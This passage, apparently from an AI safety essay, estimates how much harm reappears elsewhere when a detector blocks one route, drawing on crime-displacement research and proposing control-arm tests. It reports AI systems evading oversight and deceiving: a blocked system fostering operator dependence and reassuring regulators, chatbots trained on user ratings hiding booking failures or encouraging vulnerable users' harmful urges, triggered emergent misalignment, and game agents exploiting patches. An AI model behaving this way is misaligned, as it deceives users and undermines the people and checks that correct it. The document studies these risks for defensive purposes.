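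Dependence weakens the skills of the people who would need to correct it. In the utility example, the staff who leave are the ones who could have trained new operators. Other utilities might still have skilled staff to lend, unless they had all bought the same system.

Users' judgement is also an unreliable check on these harms. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received higher ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs, and most of these users expressed no regret. Ratings fell well below average only when people had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements and showed signs of regret. A company that trained its models on such ratings would tend to correct the harms that users notice and reinforce the ones they don't. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained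 to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were on prompts designed to invite them.

The hopeful argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, that people will fix slow problems with AI's help, also assumes that the systems are only mildly misaligned and don't sabotage the effort. That assumption fails for displaced harm. A system that turned to fostering dependence because a detector blocked its attack needs the dependence to last, so it has a reason to keep the operators from recovering their skills and to reassure the regulator who might order them to do so. The time that a slow harm leaves for correction also gives the system time to weaken the people who would correct it. *p* is therefore probably lower for displaced harm than for a similar harm that nobody intended.

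The critique also makes the best case it can for gradual disempowerment, which its author found "more convincing than I expected". In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Customers come to prefer systems that play down the long-term risks, and they dismiss the minority who use more truthful ones as attacking their status. The correctors survive and have good evidence, but too few people listen to them.

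### Displaced harm and harm that would happen anyway

None of this shows that detectors cause displacement. Gradual disempowerment requires only competition and AI systems that are better than people at most jobs, so it can happen without a blocked optimiser. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional, multi-agent risk, meaning that the harm arises from interactions and can't be traced to a single agent. Chemical and biological attacks fall into the opposite classes because someone intends them and a single agent can carry them out. If people became dependent on AI after developers installed detectors for such attacks, the detectors might not have caused it. Sharma and colleagues' data also don't link the rise in disempowerment potential to a harm that a detector had blocked.

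*r* should include only the harm that displacement adds. Suppose there is already a 10% chance of permanent lock-in, and a displaced campaign raises it to 12%. If lock-in is as bad as the blocked act, *r* is 0.02. Attributing the whole 12% to the detector would make *r* six times too high.

Background harm can change *r* in either direction. It lowers *r* if operators already depend on AI so heavily that a displaced campaign could add little harm. If they are only partly dependent, it can raise *r*, because the campaign starts with fewer correctors to overcome and may succeed where it would otherwise have failed. *r* could therefore rise early in gradual disempowerment and fall towards the end.

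To separate the two kinds of harm, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without the detector over the same period. A rise in manipulation or dependence after a detector is added wouldn't show that the detector caused it, because both may have been rising already.

### A range for *r*

The table sets *w* to one, on the assumption that each route, if left uncorrected, would be as bad as the act the detector blocked. It keeps *d* at 0.05. The values of *p* are judgements based on the evidence above, and someone who trusts institutions more or less could reasonably choose different values.

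| Route | Severity if uncorrected | Speed | Reversibility | Do correctors survive? | *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating public opinion | Bad laws or leaders | Weeks to months | Most of the effect fades within a year | Mostly | At least 0.95 | At most 0.1 |
| Manipulating one major decision | Depends on the decision | Minutes to days | Poor once people have acted on it | Yes, but they may be too late | 0.5–0.9 | 0.15–0.5 |
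| Dependence | Loss of control over an essential service | Years | Good only while enough skilled people remain | Fewer each year | 0.5–0.95 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Lock-in already under way | Permanent loss of control over the future | Years to decades | Poor, and none once complete | Few | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–0.9 |

A defensible range for *r* today is about 0.1 to 0.5 for a detector that blocks an extinction-scale catastrophe. The last row is higher because it describes a campaign that begins after most correctors have gone. A campaign that began now would have to pass through earlier stages, in which people could still stop it. If gradual disempowerment continues, more campaigns will start in conditions like the last row's, and the range will move towards 1.

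Few outcomes are worse than extinction, so *w* is unlikely to be much above one if the blocked attack would certainly have succeeded. If *w* is one or less, neither *r* nor *s* can exceed one, and displacement alone can't make the detector harmful. But many attacks would fail. If an attempt to cause extinction had a one in five chance of success, while a slow campaign would certainly end as badly unless someone corrected it, *w* would be five and *r* would range from about 0.5 to 2.6.

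The range for *r* is higher still for attacks that people could recover from. Suppose permanent loss of control over a region's electricity is ten times as bad as an attack whose damage engineers could repair in months. Then *r* is between about 1 and 5. At the upper end, a ban on sabotage lowers total harm only if less than about a fifth of the blocked activity reappears as dependence.

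## Take a first estimate of displacement from crime and terrorism

A fifth is a low threshold, so it matters how much blocked activity usually reappears. Criminologists have studied this in people for half a century. People search for ways to get what they want, and governments have often blocked only some of those ways, so the record of crime and terrorism gives a first range for *s*.

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement. Offenders may change the time, place, target or method of a crime, or turn to a different type of crime. Guerette calls displacement benign if the new crimes do less total harm than the old ones, and malign if they do more, so the dividing line is *s* × *r* = 1. If a measure prevents 100 thefts in one district and 50 similar thefts appear in the next, *s* is 0.5 and the displacement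 is benign.

### Steering locks in Britain and West Germany

From 1971, every new car sold in Britain had a steering column lock, which engages when the driver removes the key. Older cars didn't have one, so thieves could still steal them easily.

*Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) compared about 40 recent car thefts from each of London's 23 main police divisions in 1969 with a similar sample from 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the thefts in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, although their share of the cars on the road had risen slightly. The risk to a new car fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to an old car nearly doubled. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the locks worked and had probably led some thieves to steal older cars instead.

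Car theft was rising anyway, so displacement may explain only part of the doubling. The reported risks imply that thefts per car rose by about half overall. To estimate *s*, we have to guess how much the risk to every car would have risen without the locks. The table shows three guesses, scaled to 100 thefts in 1969 and assuming a constant number of cars.

| Rise in risk without the locks | Thefts of new cars prevented | Extra thefts of old cars | *s* |
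|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 27 | 27 | About 1 |
| 70% | 31 | 14 | 0.45 |
| 88% | 35 | 0 | About 0 |

So the British figures fit almost any value of *s*. Other serious crime in London rose only 22% between 1970 and 1974, but using that figure would give an *s* of about 2.5. A prevented theft is unlikely to have caused two or three others, so car theft must have been rising faster than other crime for reasons unrelated to the locks. Car theft rose another 34% in 1974, when the number of registered cars fell slightly.

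West Germany required steering column locks on old cars as well as new ones, and gave owners until the middle of 1962 to fit them. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20%, according to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), but the immediate effect on cars alone is unknown. Mayhew and colleagues had earlier reported that car thefts fell by 62% between 1960 and 1963, and argued that real benefits require protecting a whole class of property at once. Webb corrected their figure because the German statistics had included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards.

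Thefts per car in Germany then fell throughout the 1970s, while thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew until they made up 70% of all vehicle thefts in 1980. The law exempted the slowest mopeds, so thieves may have moved to vehicles without locks. But motorcycle locks are also easier to defeat than car locks, because a thief can lift the front wheel and push the motorcycle away. In the 1980s a helmet law reduced moped and motorcycle thefts, and Webb found no sign that thieves went back to cars. He thinks this supports the idea that sudden, complete coverage had destroyed a "car theft culture" among young people.

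British thieves had more time to adapt, but unprotected cars gradually became scarcer. In 1973 thieves took about one in 32 of London's unprotected cars. Mayhew and colleagues calculated that in 1980, when about four-fifths of cars would have locks, thieves would have to take one in 13 of the unprotected cars to steal the same number, and they expected casual theft to fall before then. Webb found that the overall theft rate leveled off after 1980, but owners recovered a shrinking share of stolen cars, which suggests the locks discouraged joyriders more than professionals, who steal cars to sell.

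### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists usually deal with background trends by comparing three areas. The response area gets the new measure, the buffer area is where displaced crime would probably go, and the comparison area is one that the measure shouldn't affect. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* combined the three in the *weighted displacement quotient*, or WDQ. If *R*, *D* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the response, buffer and comparison areas, and the subscripts *b* and *a* mean before and after, then the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as

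WDQ = (*D<sub>a</sub>*/*C<sub>a</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*/*C<sub>b</sub>*) / (*R<sub>a</sub>*/*C<sub>a</sub>* − *R<sub>b</sub>*/*C<sub>b</sub>*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that police light the streets of one district. Burglaries there fall from 200 to 110. They rise from 150 to 198 in the surrounding streets and from 1,000 to 1,100 in a similar district across the city. Dividing each count by the similar district's count for the same period gives a numerator of 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 for the surrounding streets and a denominator of 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 for the lit district. The WDQ is 0.03 / −0.10 = −0.3.

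The same result is easier to picture in numbers of burglaries. Burglaries rose by 10% in the comparison district, so the lit district would have had 220 without the lights, and the lights prevented 110 of them. The surrounding streets would have had 165 burglaries but had 33 more. Since 33 is 30% of 110, *s* is 0.3, and the city had 77 fewer burglaries than it would have had without the lights. Without the comparison district, we would have divided the rise of 48 in the surrounding streets by the fall of 90 in the lit district and estimated *s* at 0.53.

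A WDQ between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain. Below −1, displacement outweighed the gain, if all the crimes are equally harmful. A WDQ above zero means crime also fell in the buffer area, relative to the comparison area. Criminologists call such a fall at unguarded targets *diffusion of benefits*. Offenders may also avoid nearby targets because they don't know where a new measure stops or because they overestimate the risk it creates.

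The WDQ measures only the net effect. If 40 burglaries move into the surrounding streets while the new lights deter 40 others there, the quotient is zero. It also misses burglars who go further away or take up fraud. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, adds that the WDQ can't be given a confidence interval, and proposes a different statistic that has one. The quotient is least reliable when a measure barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero and a few chance burglaries can change the result enormously.

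### What the reviews count

Guerette and Kate Bowers searched evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, which makes crimes harder or riskier to commit without trying to change offenders. They found 102 evaluations that checked for displacement or diffusion, often in several ways.

| Change looked for | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
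| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of examinations in which researchers saw signs of displacement. It doesn't give an *s* of 0.26, because *s* is the share of crime displaced. Suppose ten projects each prevent 100 crimes. If every project displaces 10 of them, researchers find displacement in all the examinations, but *s* is 0.1. If three projects displace all 100 and the others displace none, researchers find displacement in only 30% of the examinations, but *s* is higher, at 0.3.

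The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, that many of the evaluations had weak designs, and that most didn't allow displacement to be compared with the size of the gain. In the 13 studies that did allow this comparison for displacement to other places, displacement tended to be smaller than the gain when it occurred, according to the Center's *The Evidence on Displacement*. An earlier review by the criminologist John Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies.

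Reviews of policing are similarly encouraging. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement when police concentrated on particular places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and also found that displacement was uncommon, which suggests that the 2011 result wasn't due to small target areas.

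These policing reviews mostly concern crime that moves from place to place, whereas a system that turns from sabotage to manipulation changes its method or its type of offence. In Guerette and Bowers's table, diffusion is more common than displacement only for changes of place. In the other 300 examinations, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. The balance between the two in the bottom row therefore comes from the kind of displacement least like the AI case.

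Displacement is also easiest to miss when offenders switch to crimes that victims rarely report. The Center gives internet fraud and shoplifting as examples and says the reviews may undercount displacement for this reason. Manipulation would be at least as hard to count, since people often don't know they have been deceived.

### Metal detectors and terrorism

Most of the offenders in these studies were probably less determined than terrorists, who may be a better guide to an AI system that persistently pursues one aim. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), by the economists Enders and Sandler, examined transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model uses the recent numbers of all kinds of attack to predict the number of each kind in a quarter, and allows for a change when a new policy begins. If kidnappings rise by more than the earlier pattern would predict when airports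 install metal detectors, that is evidence that terrorists switched from hijacking to kidnapping.

Enders and Sandler found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and incidents in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages. Attacks in their "diplomatic incidents" category fell along with hijackings, so not every unguarded form of attack increased. Enders explains the switch in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. Terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so if one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they carry out more of a similar kind.

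These results are better evidence that terrorists switch to other kinds of attack than of how many attacks they switch. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, reports almost no high-quality evidence on which measures work. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but describes substitution only as a possibility.

The replacement attacks may also do more harm. In an account from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concludes that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. If ten blocked attacks led to six new ones that each did twice as much harm, *s* would be 0.6, *r* would be 2, and total harm would rise by a fifth.

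A reasonable first range for *s* is 0 to 0.5 for opportunistic offenders and 0.5 to 1 for determined groups that know several methods. Considerable evidence supports the lower range, but the upper range is mostly a judgement based on the direction of Enders and Sandler's results and the persistence of professional car thieves.

### Which human limits would an AI system share?

Human offenders often give up because switching takes effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. An AI system can compare thousands of plans using some computing time, which raises *s*. Carrying out a plan can still be slow, though, so *s* rises less for dependence than for a persuasive message.

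People are more limited by their skills than a capable AI system would be. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish "specific" displacement, to a similar crime, from "general" displacement, to a very different one. They doubted that burglars would often start robbing banks, which takes teamwork, or robbing people in the street, which means confronting the victim. But one language model can write code and out-argue a professional canvasser. It could switch from a cyberattack to manipulation without learning new skills, so for this kind of switch *s* should be higher for AI systems than for people.

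Habit limits displacement among offenders, who prefer places, targets and methods they already know, and it partly limits displacement in AI systems too. Training gives models habits, so a model with frozen weights may keep attempting a blocked act or return to its ordinary work, which lowers *s*. This protection may last only while developers keep the detector's results out of training.

Motive is harder to compare. Hägele and colleagues found that present models make inconsistent errors, which suggests that the models may resemble joyriders more than professional thieves. That would keep *s* low for now. But even strongly motivated people don't always switch to another method. Mayhew and colleagues cite a study of Birmingham in the 1960s, where the suicide rate fell by 45% after the domestic gas supply became much less poisonous, and violent suicides didn't increase. Many people don't treat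 different means to the same end as interchangeable. An optimiser that scores only outcomes would, so it would have a higher *s* than people with an equally strong motive.

People also differ, so a new lock makes some thieves stop and others adapt, and *s* falls somewhere in between. Many copies of one model working on similar tasks would be more likely to stop or switch together. An average from human crime could therefore be wrong for almost every model, too high for some and too low for others.

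Diffusion of benefits may carry over least well to AI, because it depends partly on offenders not knowing where a measure stops applying. A detector for a sharply defined catastrophe has an exact boundary, and a system that knows the specification, or can easily probe the detector, has little reason to avoid acts just outside it. If the system can't find the boundary, it may avoid some harmless acts and some harmful ones that the detector would have missed, and *s* would fall.

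Most of these differences raise *s* for a capable system with a steady aim and several usable routes, so 0.5 to 1 is the better starting range there. A range of 0 to 0.5 is more plausible for a system that rarely searches for another route.

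## Test AI models for displacement

Researchers can test an AI model for displacement by giving the same tasks to two copies of it, only one of which has a guard. This lets them measure *s* for the model they plan to deploy, instead of estimating it from studies of thieves and hijackers. Criminologists can't make such a close comparison, because they can't run the same city both with and without new street lights.

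### Measure both channels with and without the guard

Suppose engineers want to know whether a sabotage detector would lead the power grid system to deceive its operators. They build a simulated grid with simulated operators, and decide in advance which acts count as sabotage (the guarded harm) and which count as deception (the unguarded harm). They count both kinds of act in two copies of the system. Then they switch on the detector for one copy, give both copies the same further training, and count again. The table shows made-up results, in harmful acts per 1,000 episodes.

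| Copy | Sabotage before | Sabotage after | Deception before | Deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the detector | 40 | 5 | 10 | 24 |
| Without the detector | 40 | 40 | 10 | 12 |

The detector prevented 35 acts of sabotage. Deception rose by 14 in the copy with the detector, but it also rose by 2 in the *control arm*, the copy without one, so the detector accounts for only 12 of the extra acts. The displacement share is therefore

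*s* = 12/35 ≈ 0.34

Without the control arm, the engineers would have divided 14 by 35 and estimated *s* at 0.4. In general, let *G* and *U* be the rates of guarded and unguarded harm, with the subscripts *b* and *a* for before and after, and a prime for the control arm. Then

*s* = [(*U<sub>a</sub>* − *U<sub>b</sub>*) − (*U*′<sub>*a*</sub> − *U*′<sub>*b*</sub>)] / [(*G<sub>b</sub>* − *G<sub>a</sub>*) − (*G*′<sub>*b*</sub> − *G*′<sub>*a*</sub>)]

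Here the detector would backfire only if *r* were more than 35/12, or about 2.9, meaning that the average displaced act of deception did more than that many times as much harm as an act of sabotage. The test doesn't measure *r* itself.

A thousand episodes are too few to estimate *s* precisely. Counts of 24 and 12 can differ by chance, and a 95% interval for *s* would run from about 0 to 0.7. With 10,000 episodes and the same rates, it would run from about 0.24 to 0.45.

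Running more episodes doesn't help if training gives different results each time. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained ten copies of a model the same way with different random seeds. Under one prompt, some copies never showed the unwanted behaviour and others showed it up to 90% of the time. Each arm of the test therefore needs several training runs, and the error bars should include the variation between them.

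The engineers also have to use the detector in the test the same way they will use it afterward. If it will only screen the actions of a frozen model, the test has to report a failed command to the model and leave it enough steps to try something else. If the detector's results will also feed into training, the engineers have to retrain the model with and without those results.

### How the test can mislead

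The estimate includes only the harms that the test measures. Suppose the detector also leads the system to make operators more dependent on it, at a rate of 10 extra acts per 1,000 episodes, and nobody measures dependence. The true *s* is then 22/35, or about 0.63, but the test still gives 0.34, and a control arm can't correct the error. Slow harms are the easiest to leave out, because an operator's skills won't fade in an episode that simulates one afternoon.

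Researchers can also overlook a second route in data they know well. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found one in ImageNet, the most popular collection of test photographs in computer vision. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark naming a carton factory or a contact there, so models learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a carton. When the researchers added a watermark to all the test photographs, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

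A second source of error is a judge with the same blind spot as the guard. If the judge missed the 12 displaced acts of deception for the same reason the guard did, the test would give an *s* of zero. This is a risk when researchers use one AI model for both jobs. Williams and colleagues, who trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users, used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the training data and to measure most of the harms. In one follow-up experiment, their harm measure didn't count encouragement to overspend or overeat unless the judge also saw that the user was gullible. They caught the model talking users out of bookings because they had a measure specifically for that tactic.

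The blind spot may also lie in the world model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, an agent learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. It found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, a trick that didn't work in the real game. A system that plans around a detector could similarly find a catastrophe that the world model fails to predict. Testers who use the same world model to count catastrophes will miss it, so they should use a separate simulator.

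Finally, a model may be too weak to find the second route. Williams and colleagues used a training method that found better-rewarded behaviour only by random sampling. When they tried to optimise conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase harm beyond the level of one- or two-step conversations. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. Testers can check whether a model is too weak by adding a third arm that rewards it directly for the unguarded harm. If the model can't learn deception even then, a low *s* shows only that it is incapable of deception. Testers should also repeat the test for each more capable model.

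### When training finds another route

Williams and colleagues used a design close to this one with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially behaved well in almost every case. A second model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. The researchers used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

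| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | To hide the failure of the booking tool |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

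The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The researchers tried four versions of the guard, the GPT-4o-mini filter. One prompted GPT-4o-mini with a general question about harm, another gave it a written set of principles, and a third had it rate harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. The fourth trained the chatbot against the vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. All four often reduced harm, and none was clearly the best.

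In the booking setting, the filtered model talked users out of booking instead of lying to them. The unfiltered run serves as a control because it had the same users and the same reward. The researchers had even told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception. In both the booking and advice settings, many conversations that passed the filter were still harmful because the judge had trouble recognising subtle persuasion. The filter was meant to catch every kind of harm, so this experiment is closest to the case of a leaky detector.

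The harm ratio was probably below one for each user, because someone who is talked out of a trip loses only the trip, while someone with a false confirmation may arrive at the airport without a ticket. But users will discover that a confirmation was false, while they may never learn that they were deceived into giving up a trip.

#### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li and colleagues measured both channels much more precisely, in image classifiers. A *shortcut* is a cue that usually gives the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the task. The researchers built a set of pictures, UrbanCars, in which a classifier has to decide whether a car is a city type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. A second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the type of car in 95% of them, independently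 of the background.

They then tried four existing methods that use labels for a shortcut to reduce a model's reliance on it, usually by reweighting or resampling the training pictures. The table shows the results when a method had labels for the background but not for the object. The three middle columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with a mix of pictures like the one in training, with gains shown as negative numbers. The last column is calculated from the reported figures, assuming all four combinations of helpful and misleading cues are equally common.

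| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 | 75% |
| DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 | 77% |
| gDRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 75% |
| SUBG | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 75% |
| DI | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 83% |

All four methods made the classifier rely less on the background and more on the object. Dividing the added loss in the object column by the loss avoided in the background column gives something like *s*, which ranges from about 0.5 to 1.6. When the researchers labelled the objects instead, it ranged from 1.5 to 3.3.

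Yet average accuracy stayed the same or improved for every method in the table, because removing one shortcut helped on pictures in which both cues mislead, even though the classifier relied more on the other shortcut. A similar effect could make detectors more useful than *s* suggests. If some of the worst plans need both sabotage and deception, a sabotage detector stops them even when it increases deception. But the overall result can also get worse. With labels for the object only, SUBG increased the loss from misleading backgrounds from 15.4 points to 60.2, and average accuracy fell from 74% to 64%.

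The displacement largely disappeared when the methods had labels for both shortcuts. DI then lost at most 2.2 points on any kind of misleading picture, although accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to 89.0%. Li and colleagues also developed a method that needs only a list of the shortcuts, not a label on each picture. It kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at 96.7% and lost less than 6 points on each of the three kinds of misleading picture. Covering every shortcut therefore worked, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy, when people knew all the shortcuts in advance.

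The classifier switched cues because both predicted the same answer and training made one of them less useful. A classifier doesn't plan, so the experiment doesn't show how often a language model would switch between kinds of harm. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cited the result and left measuring how such shortcuts affect one another to future work.

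#### Patched games

Dharna and colleagues describe agents that found new exploits after researchers patched old ones. In one experiment, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space without edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall at an angle that the physics simulator handled badly.

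In another case, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units in the game StarCraft II. Some of those units have shields that recharge, so the agents let the shields recharge and then damaged the units again. After a patch, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought the battle for them.

These cases fit the nearest unblocked strategy pattern, but we can't estimate *s* from them, because nobody trained unpatched agents for as long to see whether they would have found the later exploits anyway. In StarCraft, the second exploit also appeared in runs without the extra rewards for intermediate achievements, so the patch wasn't the only change. Dharna and colleagues also chose their cases because they were surprising. Two accounts in the same collection describe patches that seem to have held. An agent rewarded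 for seeing new images in Pokémon stood watching animated flowers and water. After its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, it explored the rest of the map. A robot hand learned to look as if it were holding an object by moving between the object and the camera, and the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the human judges see depth.

### Harm in contexts that nobody tests

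An average can hide harm that falls on a few people. The therapy setting in Williams and colleagues' study included both users who would reward bad advice and users who wouldn't. Notes about each user suggested either that they were gullible and relied too much on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else proper advice. If it harmed every vulnerable user, the overall rate of harm would be 20 per 1,000 conversations, and a test using only users who made their own decisions would detect none.

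The safest test sample comes from the same population that supplied the training feedback. Adding gullible people to another sample isn't enough, because the model may pick its targets by an arbitrary cue. In one variant, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the first group faster than it had with notes about gullibility. In another, both kinds of user opened the conversation in the same way, and the model told them apart as the conversation went on, though with many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

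Standard benchmarks were little help. Williams and colleagues tested their models for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and the scores were often close to the original model's. The difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable.

They also mixed examples of good behaviour from two safety datasets into the training data. These examples reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but they improved the benchmark scores. The added examples didn't displace the harm, which mostly stayed where it was. But someone who used the benchmarks to measure both channels would see less harm after the safety training and no increase elsewhere, and would wrongly conclude that the training had worked with an *s* of zero.

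#### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues studied a similar problem in *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing good examples in with the bad ones. When the researchers did this with GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code.

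The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to put the answer in a Python string, which resembles a coding task. A model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and a GPT-4.1 model did so 31.2% of the time. In a simpler version, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

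On average, misalignment fell in both chat and coding as the share of good examples in the mixture rose, so these figures don't show that the good examples moved misalignment from chat into coding. On some questions, though, adding good examples increased the rate of misaligned answers under the coding instruction over part of the range. The researchers trained six models at each of three key mixtures and found that this increase was more than noise. These increases, which the average hides, are weak evidence of displacement between contexts.

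Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with *inoculation prompting* gives a clearer example. This method adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested by the user, so the model has less reason to behave that way by default. They used training data that made GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format, then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten models identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced substantial rates. The same instructions had no consistent effect on models trained without inoculation, so the method had probably created the trigger. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour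 returned only with instructions very close to the original.

Developers of leading models face the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training on human feedback. Engineers running the displacement test therefore have to measure each harm in several contexts, including some that resemble the guarded context.

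### When a guard also reduces other harms

In some of the same experiments, training in one context also reduced harm in another, much as street lighting can reduce burglary in the next street. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers became very rare in chat, and with the coding instruction they fell to 0.41%, compared with zero in a model that never saw the insecure code and 25% in models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code.

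One explanation is that different harms come from a shared tendency, so weakening it reduces them all. Williams and colleagues found some support for this: a model that had learned to nudge users towards harmful choices in the advice setting also consistently lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them. If bad behaviour can spread between tasks, good behaviour may spread too, but when they mixed in general safety data, it had little effect. The order of training may explain part of the difference, since Dubiński and colleagues stopped rewarding the bad behaviour before they began the chat training, while Williams and colleagues kept rewarding it throughout.

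A system that still gains from controlling the grid resembles the second case, because a detector leaves the reward for control in place. The encouraging result is more relevant to developers who have already removed the incentive for the harm.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* casts doubt on a shared tendency. Its model learned by reinforcement to exploit flaws in the reward, and could sometimes find new exploits in new environments. But it didn't become more broadly misaligned, and the habit carried over very little beyond seeking reward "when it can do so fairly easily". If this result is typical, training against one harm may not reduce others much either. It would also suggest that a blocked model turns to a second route mainly when that route is easy, so *s* would be low for long, difficult strategies such as making operators dependent.

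Displacement also varies with the guard in image classifiers. When Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures with random watermarks, its bias towards cartons fell from 30 points to 14, and the other shortcuts they measured hardly changed, with background reliance going from 5.19 points to 5.34. When they instead trained against reliance on texture, the carton bias rose from 30 points to 36, possibly because changing a picture's texture can make the watermark stand out more. Two guards on the same model can therefore have different values of *s*, so the engineers need to test each one separately.

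### From these experiments to catastrophe detectors

None of these experiments used a catastrophe detector. The judge in the chatbot experiments checked for every kind of harm and often missed it, whereas a detector checks for one well-defined type of event and may catch almost every case. The other guards changed the model's training, which could weaken a shared tendency to cause harm. A detector can't do this if it only screens the actions of a frozen model.

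A direct test could use harmless stand-ins for real harms. In the simulated grid, the detector might watch for a command that opens too many breakers at once, which a short program can detect without error. The system would be rewarded for keeping control of the grid, which it could do through either sabotage or operator dependence. To model dependence, the simulation would need operators who lose some skill each time they accept the system's advice without checking it, and episodes that cover several simulated years. The engineers would run three versions of the system, one with the detector, one without it, and one rewarded directly for making the operators dependent.

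The third version determines how to interpret a low *s*, such as 0.2. If the third version readily made the operators dependent, this model could have used the second route and mostly didn't, which would be a good reason to drop the starting range of 0.5 to 1 for that model and detector. If the third version failed too, the engineers would have learned almost nothing about what a stronger model would do.

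## Choose between adding detectors and weakening the search

If a test finds a high *s*, engineers can add detectors on the routes the system would turn to next, or weaken the search so that the system is less likely to turn to them. A detector on one of those routes lowers *s* if it blocks the displaced acts, and lowers *r* if it only warns people in time to stop them. A weaker search can also lower *s*, and it lowers *b*, the probability that the system attempts the harmful act. It can lower *b* even for harms that nobody has listed.

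### Turn a diffuse harm into a threshold

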